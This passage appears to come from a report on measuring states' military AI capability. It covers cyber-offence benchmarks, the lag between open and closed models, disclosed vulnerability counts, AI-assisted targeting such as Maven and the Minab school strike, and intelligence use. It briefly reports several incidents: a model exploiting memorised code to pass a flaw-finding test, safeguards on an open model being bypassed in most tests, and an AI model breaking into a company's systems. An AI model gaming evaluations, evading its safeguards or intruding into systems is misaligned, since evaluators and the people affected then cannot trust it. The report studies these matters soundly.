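Armed forces don't publish a measure of their AI capabilities comparable to a revenue figure. Cyber operations are probably the military use with the best public evidence, because an evaluator can build a network, tell a model to break into it and record how far it gets. But these tests only measure what the model can do, so an analyst still has to work out what a particular state or company could do with it.

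### What cyber tests measure

An attacker usually has to find a flaw in the target's software, develop an exploit (code that uses the flaw) and then move through the target's network to the machine or data they want. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against confusing finding flaws with developing exploits, since progress in one doesn't necessarily mean progress in the other.

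ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well a model can develop exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It awards up to 16 marks per flaw, depending on how much control the exploit gains. To test whole attacks, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses in them. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack alone. Fewer tests measure how well models find flaws. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the leading models still had clear room to improve.

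Whether two models look equal can depend on the test. In August 2026 Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, in which a model is given a description of an old flaw and must write code that triggers it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 was far behind on ExploitBench, with 54.4 per cent to Mythos 5's 78.0, and in a six-hour test of exploit development it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, so a near-tie there is weak evidence of which model is better.

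Models may also remember the answers to a test. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model had used its memory of the original code in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Sometimes this gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem doesn't obviously favour open or closed models. It makes scores on public code a poor guide to performance on a target's private software.

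### Open and closed models in July 2026

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 suit people with ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models of February, which put it four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

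AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model even when it was new.

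AISI concluded that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The 7-month estimate is less certain than the 4-month one because AISI has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It is also hard to know whether a model that stalls partway through a range lacks the hacking skill for the next step or is bad at keeping a long plan going. Both estimates describe the best open model on each test, and DeepSeek's result on the range implies a lag of more than 7 months.

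The open models were much cheaper. At list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. For the price of one attempt at such a task with Opus 4.5, someone could make about 45 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

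### Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks in much the same way as its general capabilities index. The benchmarks include AISI's short tasks and ranges, ExploitBench, CyberGym, and private tests from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most measure exploit development. Only one, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence, so a high score mainly indicates skill at attacking.

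The ExploitGym benchmark contains 898 real flaws, not all of which can be turned into full exploits. Its makers guessed that 60 to 70 per cent can be, so Epoch AI treats a score of 65 per cent as full marks in its index. Epoch AI found that any cap of 50 per cent or higher would give similar results. The benchmarks in the index also allow different numbers of attempts, from one to sixteen. This does little harm as long as every model gets the same number on a given benchmark, because the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty separately.

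Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on the Cyber-ECI (90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both figures compare a model with the trend, so they do not mean that Anthropic led OpenAI by four months, but Epoch AI did judge Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Some observers had thought the two models equal, partly because they had seen tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5.

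By October 2026 the best open model on the index was GLM-5.3. It matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

### Is the open-closed lag longer in cyber?

In May, Epoch AI measured a general lag of four months between open and closed models, so open models might seem to be two or three months further behind in cyber than in other work. If they are, open models would spread economic capability faster than military capability.

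Other measurements do not support this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is especially useful because it applied one method to one model in both fields. It found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyber, so the lag was shorter in cyber. Lyptus Research put the cyber lag in between, in a study with ten security professionals reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Newer figures on general ability come from Mozilla, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

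| Measured by | When (2026) | General lag | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May (general), October (cyber) | 4 months | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | July | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| AISI | July | | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | first half of the year | | 5.7 months |
| Mozilla | September | 4.4 months | |
| Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | December | 93 days | |

To test whether Epoch AI's two figures really differ, divide the difference between the lags (L) by its standard error:

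z = (L(cyber) − L(general)) / √(σ(cyber)² + σ(general)²)

Here σ is the standard error of each lag, and z should exceed about 1.6 for 90 per cent confidence. The numerator is 6.5 − 4 = 2.5 months. The 90 per cent interval for Mythos Preview, 3 to 13 months, corresponds to a standard error of about three months, which roughly indicates how precisely the Cyber-ECI converts into time. With σ(cyber) at 3, z is 0.8 even if the general lag has no error. The true σ for GLM-5.3 may be smaller, because more benchmarks can measure the capability of a model that is not at the very top. It would have to be below about 1.5 months for the difference to reach 90 per cent confidence.

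The two figures also come from different months. Epoch AI's general estimate for GLM-5.3 in November was six to seven months, the same as in cyber, so there is no good evidence that open models are further behind in cyber than in general. Nearly all the cyber estimates fall between four and seven months.

Like the general lag, these figures leave out the time between finishing a model and releasing it. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, that time is probably days for Zhipu and months for OpenAI and Anthropic.

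### Simulated networks and defended ones

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

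In December, two OpenAI models solved a much harder range called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building it, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of tokens.

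These results are impressive, but the problem was easier than the one real attackers face. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. It also thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks unaided, because many are less secure than the simulation.

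Other omissions make the tests understate what a state can do. The models worked without a human operator, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards its result as a lower bound. An experienced operator could choose the target, supply a stolen password or help the model when it gets stuck. Intelligence services can also keep the flaws they find secret for later use and build private tools around a model. No public benchmark includes those flaws or tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which ranks models on a "Cyber Weapon Index", argues for measuring the model together with its software, tools and freedom to act. The argument is sound, although Booz Allen is a defence contractor and may profit from the faster military adoption it recommends.

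Earlier indices of national cyber power covered strategy and institutions, which tests of models leave out. Harvard's Belfer Center scored 30 countries in 2020 and again in 2022, multiplying each country's capability by its intent for aims such as surveillance and defence. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies sorted 15 states into three tiers, with only the United States in the top one. Both indices came out before any general-purpose model could carry out an attack, so they don't show who gained from AI.

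### Counting discovered flaws

Vulnerability counts are an attractive alternative to simulations because they come from real software. Companies use a standard public register to publish the flaws they fix, with a severity for each. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April 2026 and 262 per cent in May, just after Mythos Preview became available to selected companies.

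The count combines two things:

flaws found = spending on the search × flaws found per dollar

May's figure was 3.6 times the baseline. If spending on the search also rose 3.6-fold, the new model found no more per dollar than older methods. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free model use and OpenAI had a similar programme, so spending certainly rose, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

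There is some evidence that older models could already find many of these flaws. The start-up AISLE says that even small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. However, Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves people a lot of checking.

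A comparison group can remove the effect of changes common to all firms. A post quoted in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a paper that used this method to study 13 American firms with access to Mythos Preview. These firms disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, or about 36 more per firm each month. When they were compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 per cent. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and they may already have differed from the others. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending, because the same firms received both.

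The count is also a poor measure of military power because it includes flaws that defenders found and disclosed but excludes any that attackers found and kept secret. A rising count may mean that software is becoming safer, though published fixes can help attackers until users receive them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the organization's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

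Evidence of actual attacks would be better, but it is patchy. In September, Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no increase yet in attackers' use of previously unknown flaws, and suggested that old, unpatched ones still worked well enough. A wave of critical disclosures followed a month later, which people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought the risks began to materialise then, though he also saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

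### From a model's score to an actor's capability

A score describes what a model can do for somebody who has full use of it. To apply it to an actor, ask whether the actor has access to the model, how much of the work its safeguards would block, and how many runs the actor has the compute to make. For an actor with access, a simple formula combines the other two:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − g × p)ⁿ

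Here p is the chance that one unobstructed run succeeds, g is the proportion of runs that the safeguards let through, and n is the number of runs. An actor without access has an n of zero. With the results from The Last Ones, the formula gives:

| Actor | p | g | n | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the best closed model, safeguards off | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| Uses the same model, safeguards block every run | 0.7 | 0 | 12 | 0% |
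| Has Kimi K3, safeguards allow every run | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Has Kimi K3, with more compute | 0.1 | 1 | 12 | 72% |

Twelve runs of the weaker model are thus about as likely to produce at least one success as a single run of the best model. This assumes that failures are independent and have no consequences. In a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the security team, so reliability matters more than the table suggests. The estimate of p is also very uncertain. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the true figure for twelve runs could be as low as 3 per cent or close to 100 per cent, instead of 72 per cent.

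Anthropic released Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use it to secure important software. The paper that Mediafax relays lists 13 large American firms in the programme, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. Chinese firms could not join. For several months, therefore, the model's score reflected what Anthropic, its partners and a few official testers could do with it, but not what an ordinary customer could do. It would also have been wrong to attribute that capability to the American armed forces, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic as a supplier.

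The partners used their head start of about five months to find more than 10,000 flaws, according to Anthropic's own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Zhipu also gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners at first, as Axios reported in August in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but by late September anyone could download it. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits on ExploitBench in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference is well within chance.

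**Safeguards.** Official tests switch off most of the safeguards on closed models to find the limit of what the models can do. The scores therefore reflect what the developer, or a government it gives an unrestricted version, could do with the model. They overstate what a hostile customer could get from the public version. For open models, this gap is small. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of tests with simple techniques, none of which worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Zhipu, but anyone with a model's weights can also modify it to stop refusing. Defenders benefit from that freedom too. When an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on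 capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips. Most people who download the model won't have that many. They can rent chips from a host, but the host can then refuse to run their work.

More compute also makes each attempt better. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task it could complete with 50% success rose from 3.1 to 10.5 expert hours, or 1.76 doublings. The Decoder gives the recent pace of progress as one doubling every 5.7 months, so using five times the tokens matched about ten months of model progress. This result comes from a single model, but ten months is longer than every current estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. A state with ample compute and a months-old open model might therefore do better than a small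 group with the newest closed one.

For a single target, however, money hardly constrains a state. At $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra could attempt Zero Energy 10,000 times for under $1.7 million. Access to such a model is much scarcer than money, though the NCSC expects open models of comparable cyber ability during 2027.

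## Targeting and intelligence

Targeting is the process of deciding what to attack and with which weapon. Outsiders can't test an army's targeting software the way they test a model's hacking skill, so the public evidence comes from exercises, wars, leaks and the companies that sell the software. Most of this evidence concerns the United States, and far more of it covers speed than accuracy.

### From sensor data to damage assessment

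The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target, and a human analyst confirms or rejects the label.

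Someone then nominates the object as a target. In the US Army exercises described in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), staff remove any targets they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest by priority and assign them to units that can fire. Maven helps by comparing the available aircraft and weapons on distance, fuel and time to strike. A commander approves the attack, and analysts examine the damage afterwards.

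An outsider with full access could measure each step:

| Step | What to count | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Share of the video and images that anyone reviews | Whether the data are up to date |
| Detection | Share of real targets found, and share of other objects wrongly flagged | Targets hidden from every sensor |
| Nomination | Nominations per hour, and staff per nomination | How many nominations are wrong |
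| Human approval | Time per decision, and share of nominations rejected | Whether the reviewer had any independent information |
| Strike | Targets struck per day | Whether they were the right targets |
| Damage assessment | Verified effect: what the strike destroyed and whom it killed | Any influence on the course of the war |

### How a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a drone films 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The software detects 90 per cent of the real targets and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of everything else:

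true detections = 100 × 0.90 = 90
false detections = 9,900 × 0.01 = 99

Only 90 of the software's 189 detections, or 48 per cent, are right, because only 100 of the 10,000 objects are targets. If 1,000 of them were targets, the same software would make 900 true detections and 90 false ones, so 91 per cent would be right. A test on images full of tanks therefore reveals little about how the software would perform over a city.

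Overall accuracy, the share of all objects that the software classifies correctly, is even more misleading. In the first example it is 98.9 per cent (90 targets and 9,801 harmless objects out of 10,000), but software that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent.

Processing the images ten times faster produces ten times as many detections per hour, both true and false. Human review can remove most of the errors. If a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the true detections and 10 per cent of the false ones, 81 true and about 10 false remain, so 89 per cent of the accepted detections are correct. But this works only if the reviewer has enough time and some information that the software lacked. A reviewer who checks a detection against the same outdated record the software used will approve the same mistake.

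The only public accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since. The figures do not separate missed targets from false alarms, so they cannot be used to calculate how many of the targets Maven nominated were correct.

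### Staff saved in US Army exercises

The most quoted evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held before 2024. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, so output per person was about 100 times higher.

That ratio probably exaggerates the gain. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the exercises ended with live fire at practice targets. At least 21 software companies helped develop the system, and the 20 staff do not include their engineers. Probasco also relies on interviews with people who built or used Maven, and does not specify which performance measure the two cells shared. Still, the reduction in staff is so large that much of it is probably real.

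The Army aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. With 20 people, that allows 72 seconds of one person's time per decision (20 × 3,600 / 1,000). This may be enough to confirm that a vehicle in the desert is a tank, but it is too short to investigate what a building is used for.

### The Iran war: 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The average over the 38 days was about 340 targets a day.

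CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but names no earlier campaign for comparison. The evidence on planning time is better. People familiar with a Pentagon review said that staff had previously needed hours to prepare proposed target lists and that Maven cut much of that work to minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

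The number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how many targets planners had already chosen. Central Command maintains a list of targets that the United States has compiled over decades (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). An air force with a long list and enough missiles could strike 1,000 sites in a day without finding any new ones. To isolate Maven's contribution, an analyst would need to know how many targets the same force could have struck without it.

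Reports also count different things. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while most other accounts give that as the number of targets struck. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest. Suggesting, nominating and striking a target are different steps, so their counts are not interchangeable.

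The evidence that the strikes were effective is much weaker than the evidence that they were fast. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the campaign achieved its military objectives in under forty days. By July he was reportedly telling the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted there, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The disappointing result shows that the number of strikes, 13,000, is a poor measure of what the United States could achieve by striking, but it doesn't show that Maven failed at its own task.

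### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so much of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images show walls and entrances separating it from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The database still listed the site as military in 2026.

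The role of AI is disputed. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts for failing to update the list. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the compound was a fixed target that planners had probably chosen long before. In later accounts, officials involved in the investigation said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

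In both accounts, the original error was in a record that people maintained, but the accounts differ on whether staff then skipped a check because they trusted software to do it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that public reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school independently. After the strike, Palantir added a tool that rechecks intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and it has reportedly found some anomalies. Such a check was evidently possible, though nobody can be sure it would have caught this error.

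No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the attack. The Pentagon had cut its centre for civilian protection from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to a letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026). Current and former staff told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a larger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran.

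At least one of the roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, the one in Minab, was wrong, which puts the error rate at 0.1 per cent or more. The upper limit is unknown because nobody has published a check of the other targets. The records needed for such checks may not exist in future, since the Pentagon has also scrapped a database of civilian harm, according to The Intercept (2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that a military can't say whether its AI tools make things better or worse unless it assesses the effects of operations that use them.

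### Israeli and Ukrainian systems

Israel used AI to select targets years before the Iran war. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that target-generating software had produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 Gaza conflict, whereas the military had previously found about 50 a year there.

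In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds checking each person, although a sample had suggested that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong. If that error rate held for the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

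In Ukraine, AI mostly helps drones recognise objects and stay on course for a target that an operator has chosen. A developer at the Ukrainian company Aero Center told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets, because the rest are camouflaged. All the Ukrainian drone companies the journalists spoke to leave the final decision to strike to a person. Ukraine also has an unusual measure of the verified effect of strikes. The government awards units points for hits confirmed on video, and units can spend these points on new equipment. The videos are good evidence that a vehicle burned, but the points don't count unrecorded strikes, and the rewards may steer units towards targets that earn more points.

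None of this is strong evidence about who holds power over frontier AI, because most of the software is older and specialised:

| System | Task | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's computer vision (US) | Marks objects in images and video | Specialised |
| Maven's language tools (US) | Summarise documents, answer questions and look for patterns in detections | Frontier model (Claude) |
| The Gospel and Lavender (Israel) | Recommend sites and rate people | Specialised, as far as is known |
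| Drone guidance (Ukraine) | Recognises and follows a target | Specialised and small enough to run on a drone |

Even in Maven, the older computer vision software may matter more than language models. CSIS cites an anonymous American official who credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a state could greatly speed up its targeting without a frontier model. A measure of military power over frontier AI should include only the improvement that general-purpose models bring.

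### What user counts reveal about intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts interpret intercepted messages, reports and shipping records. Language models are better suited to this work than to recognising tanks, but there is almost no public evidence of how well they do it. The most common substitute for that evidence is a count of users.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 and had more than a million users within two months. In one week in September 2026, more than two million people used it (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two thirds of the three million military and civilian personnel who have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

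Reports often confuse different kinds of user count. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described GenAI.mil's 1.5 million users as daily users. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) gave the same number without the word "daily". According to a statement from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, 1.6 million people used the platform in its first six months and entered "tens of millions" of prompts. If that means between 20 and 99 million, the average user entered between 12 and 62 prompts in half a year, or at most about two a week. The 1.5 million figure therefore almost certainly counted everyone who had ever used the platform.

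Most of those prompts probably had little to do with intelligence. At launch the platform could handle sensitive but unclassified information, and early users praised it for writing memos and making slides, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. These uses save labour, much as they would in any large office.

Maven's user count is more relevant and much smaller. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Even this count includes some people who use Maven for work other than targeting and intelligence. DefenseScoop reports that an intelligence battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division has used it to track personnel and equipment.

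User counts don't measure the quality of analysis, because an analyst who uses AI to produce a false report still counts as an active user. In spring 2026 an analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. Its answer, which combined public information with secret intercepts, wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report. American forces were preparing to board the ship, with aircraft already in the air, when officials discovered the error, according to a CNN investigation relayed by Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.

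A better test would give analysts old cases whose answers are now known, randomly allow AI in half of them, and compare errors as well as time taken. An intelligence service could also publish how often it withdraws reports written with and without AI. Neither figure is public for any state. The experts CNN consulted said that American agencies have no common standard for verifying these tools' output.

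### Budgets and contract ceilings

Money is easier to measure than the quality of analysis, but military budgets contain several kinds of figures that are easy to confuse. A contract ceiling is the most a government may pay, and it may pay far less. A budget request is the amount a department asks the legislature for. Only spending figures show what the government has actually bought.

Palantir's contract ceiling for Maven passed $1 billion in May 2025. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. The ceiling and the request can't be added together, because the ceiling covers several years and the request may pay for some of the same work. In 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts worth up to $800 million in total with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

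Anthropic's share of that was up to $200 million, about 1 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Yet until early 2026, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). A ranking of AI companies by military revenue would have put Anthropic far below Palantir, although Maven's language tools relied on Claude. Contract values understate how much a military may depend on a frontier developer, because commercial customers pay for most of a model's development.

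### What procurement notices and patents reveal about China

China publishes no figures comparable to those for Maven or GenAI.mil, so researchers look for evidence in public documents. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) invites companies to bid for some contracts and announces some of the winners. A notice may name the buying unit, the equipment it wants, the supplier and sometimes the price. In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. These included contracts for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and target recognition. All of them predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about frontier models.

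Researchers can reasonably infer from such notices what the PLA wants and which companies it deals with, but inferring what it can do is much harder. A notice shows that a unit asked for software, but not that the software arrived, worked or reached troops in the field. Equipment described as "intelligent" may contain very little AI. The most important purchases are probably secret, and a fall in the number of notices might mean that the PLA is buying less or hiding more.

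Procurement notices are even less informative for frontier AI, because a military unit can download an open-weight Chinese model without a contract. Segal describes a policy of "military-civil fusion" that speeds the flow of technologies such as AI from companies to the PLA. Some of that flow may happen through shared laboratories or direct orders, which produce no tenders to count.

Patents show which problems military researchers and defence companies are working on, and who works with whom. But an inventor can patent a method that is never used outside the laboratory, and institutions may file patents to win promotions or subsidies. China keeps patents on sensitive defence inventions secret. It usually publishes ordinary applications 18 months after filing, so most of those public in December 2026 were filed in June 2025 or earlier, and Chinese models have changed a great deal since then.

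### Secrecy as a measurement error

Secrecy would do little harm to comparisons if every state hid the same proportion of its activity. But the proportion varies:

observed amount = actual amount × visible share

Suppose state A has 100 military AI projects and half are visible, while state B has 150 and a fifth are visible. Researchers will find 50 in A and 30 in B, and will wrongly rank A above B. Collecting more public documents doesn't solve this, because the missing projects are not a random sample.

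States also choose what to reveal, and an armed force has good reason to announce how many targets it struck but not how many were wrong. Failures become public mainly where journalists, legislators and officials willing to talk can expose them. Much of what is known about Minab came out this way, and a similar error by the PLA might never become known. A simple count of reported errors would therefore make the more open country look less competent.

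A fair comparison starts by estimating, as a range, the share of each country's projects that is visible. If between 40 and 60 per cent of A's projects are visible and 50 have been observed, A has between 83 and 125 in total. If between 10 and 60 per cent of B's are visible and 30 have been observed, B has between 50 and 300. The ranges overlap, so the order is unknown. Ranking A above B would be justified only if A's lowest plausible total were higher than B's highest, or if other evidence showed which end of each range was more likely. If nobody can defend even a rough range, the entry should read "unknown" rather than zero or an average of the other countries.

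Applied to targeting, this rule leaves many gaps:

| | United States | Israel | Ukraine | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model in targeting | Yes, Claude in Maven | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Output | Over 1,000 targets struck in a day (2026) | 100 nominations a day (2021, former commander) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Accuracy | About 60%, under 30% in bad conditions (2024) | About 90% of people marked (disputed) | Under half of targets found (one developer) | Unknown |
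| Verified effect | No published rate | No published rate | Individual hits on video | Unknown |

The entries in a row measure different things, so they do not support a ranking either. Israel's 90 per cent is the share of people marked as targets who were supposedly militants, while the Ukrainian figure is the share of real targets that the software finds. The United States has the best-documented use of a frontier model in targeting. China's larger military and its access to near-frontier models make it a plausible rival, but public evidence is not enough to tell how close it is.

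## Who controls commercial use

Armed forces can keep their AI capability secret, but control over commercial AI often leaves public traces, such as government orders, contracts and share registers. Four questions test how much control an actor has:

1. Which uses can it stop?
2. How fast can it stop them?
3. What would stopping them cost the actor itself?
4. How long would others need to replace what it withheld?

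A high cost to the actor makes its threats less believable, and a quick replacement makes them less harmful. For a customer who loses a model, the damage is roughly

loss = v × min(D, R) + q × max(0, D − R)

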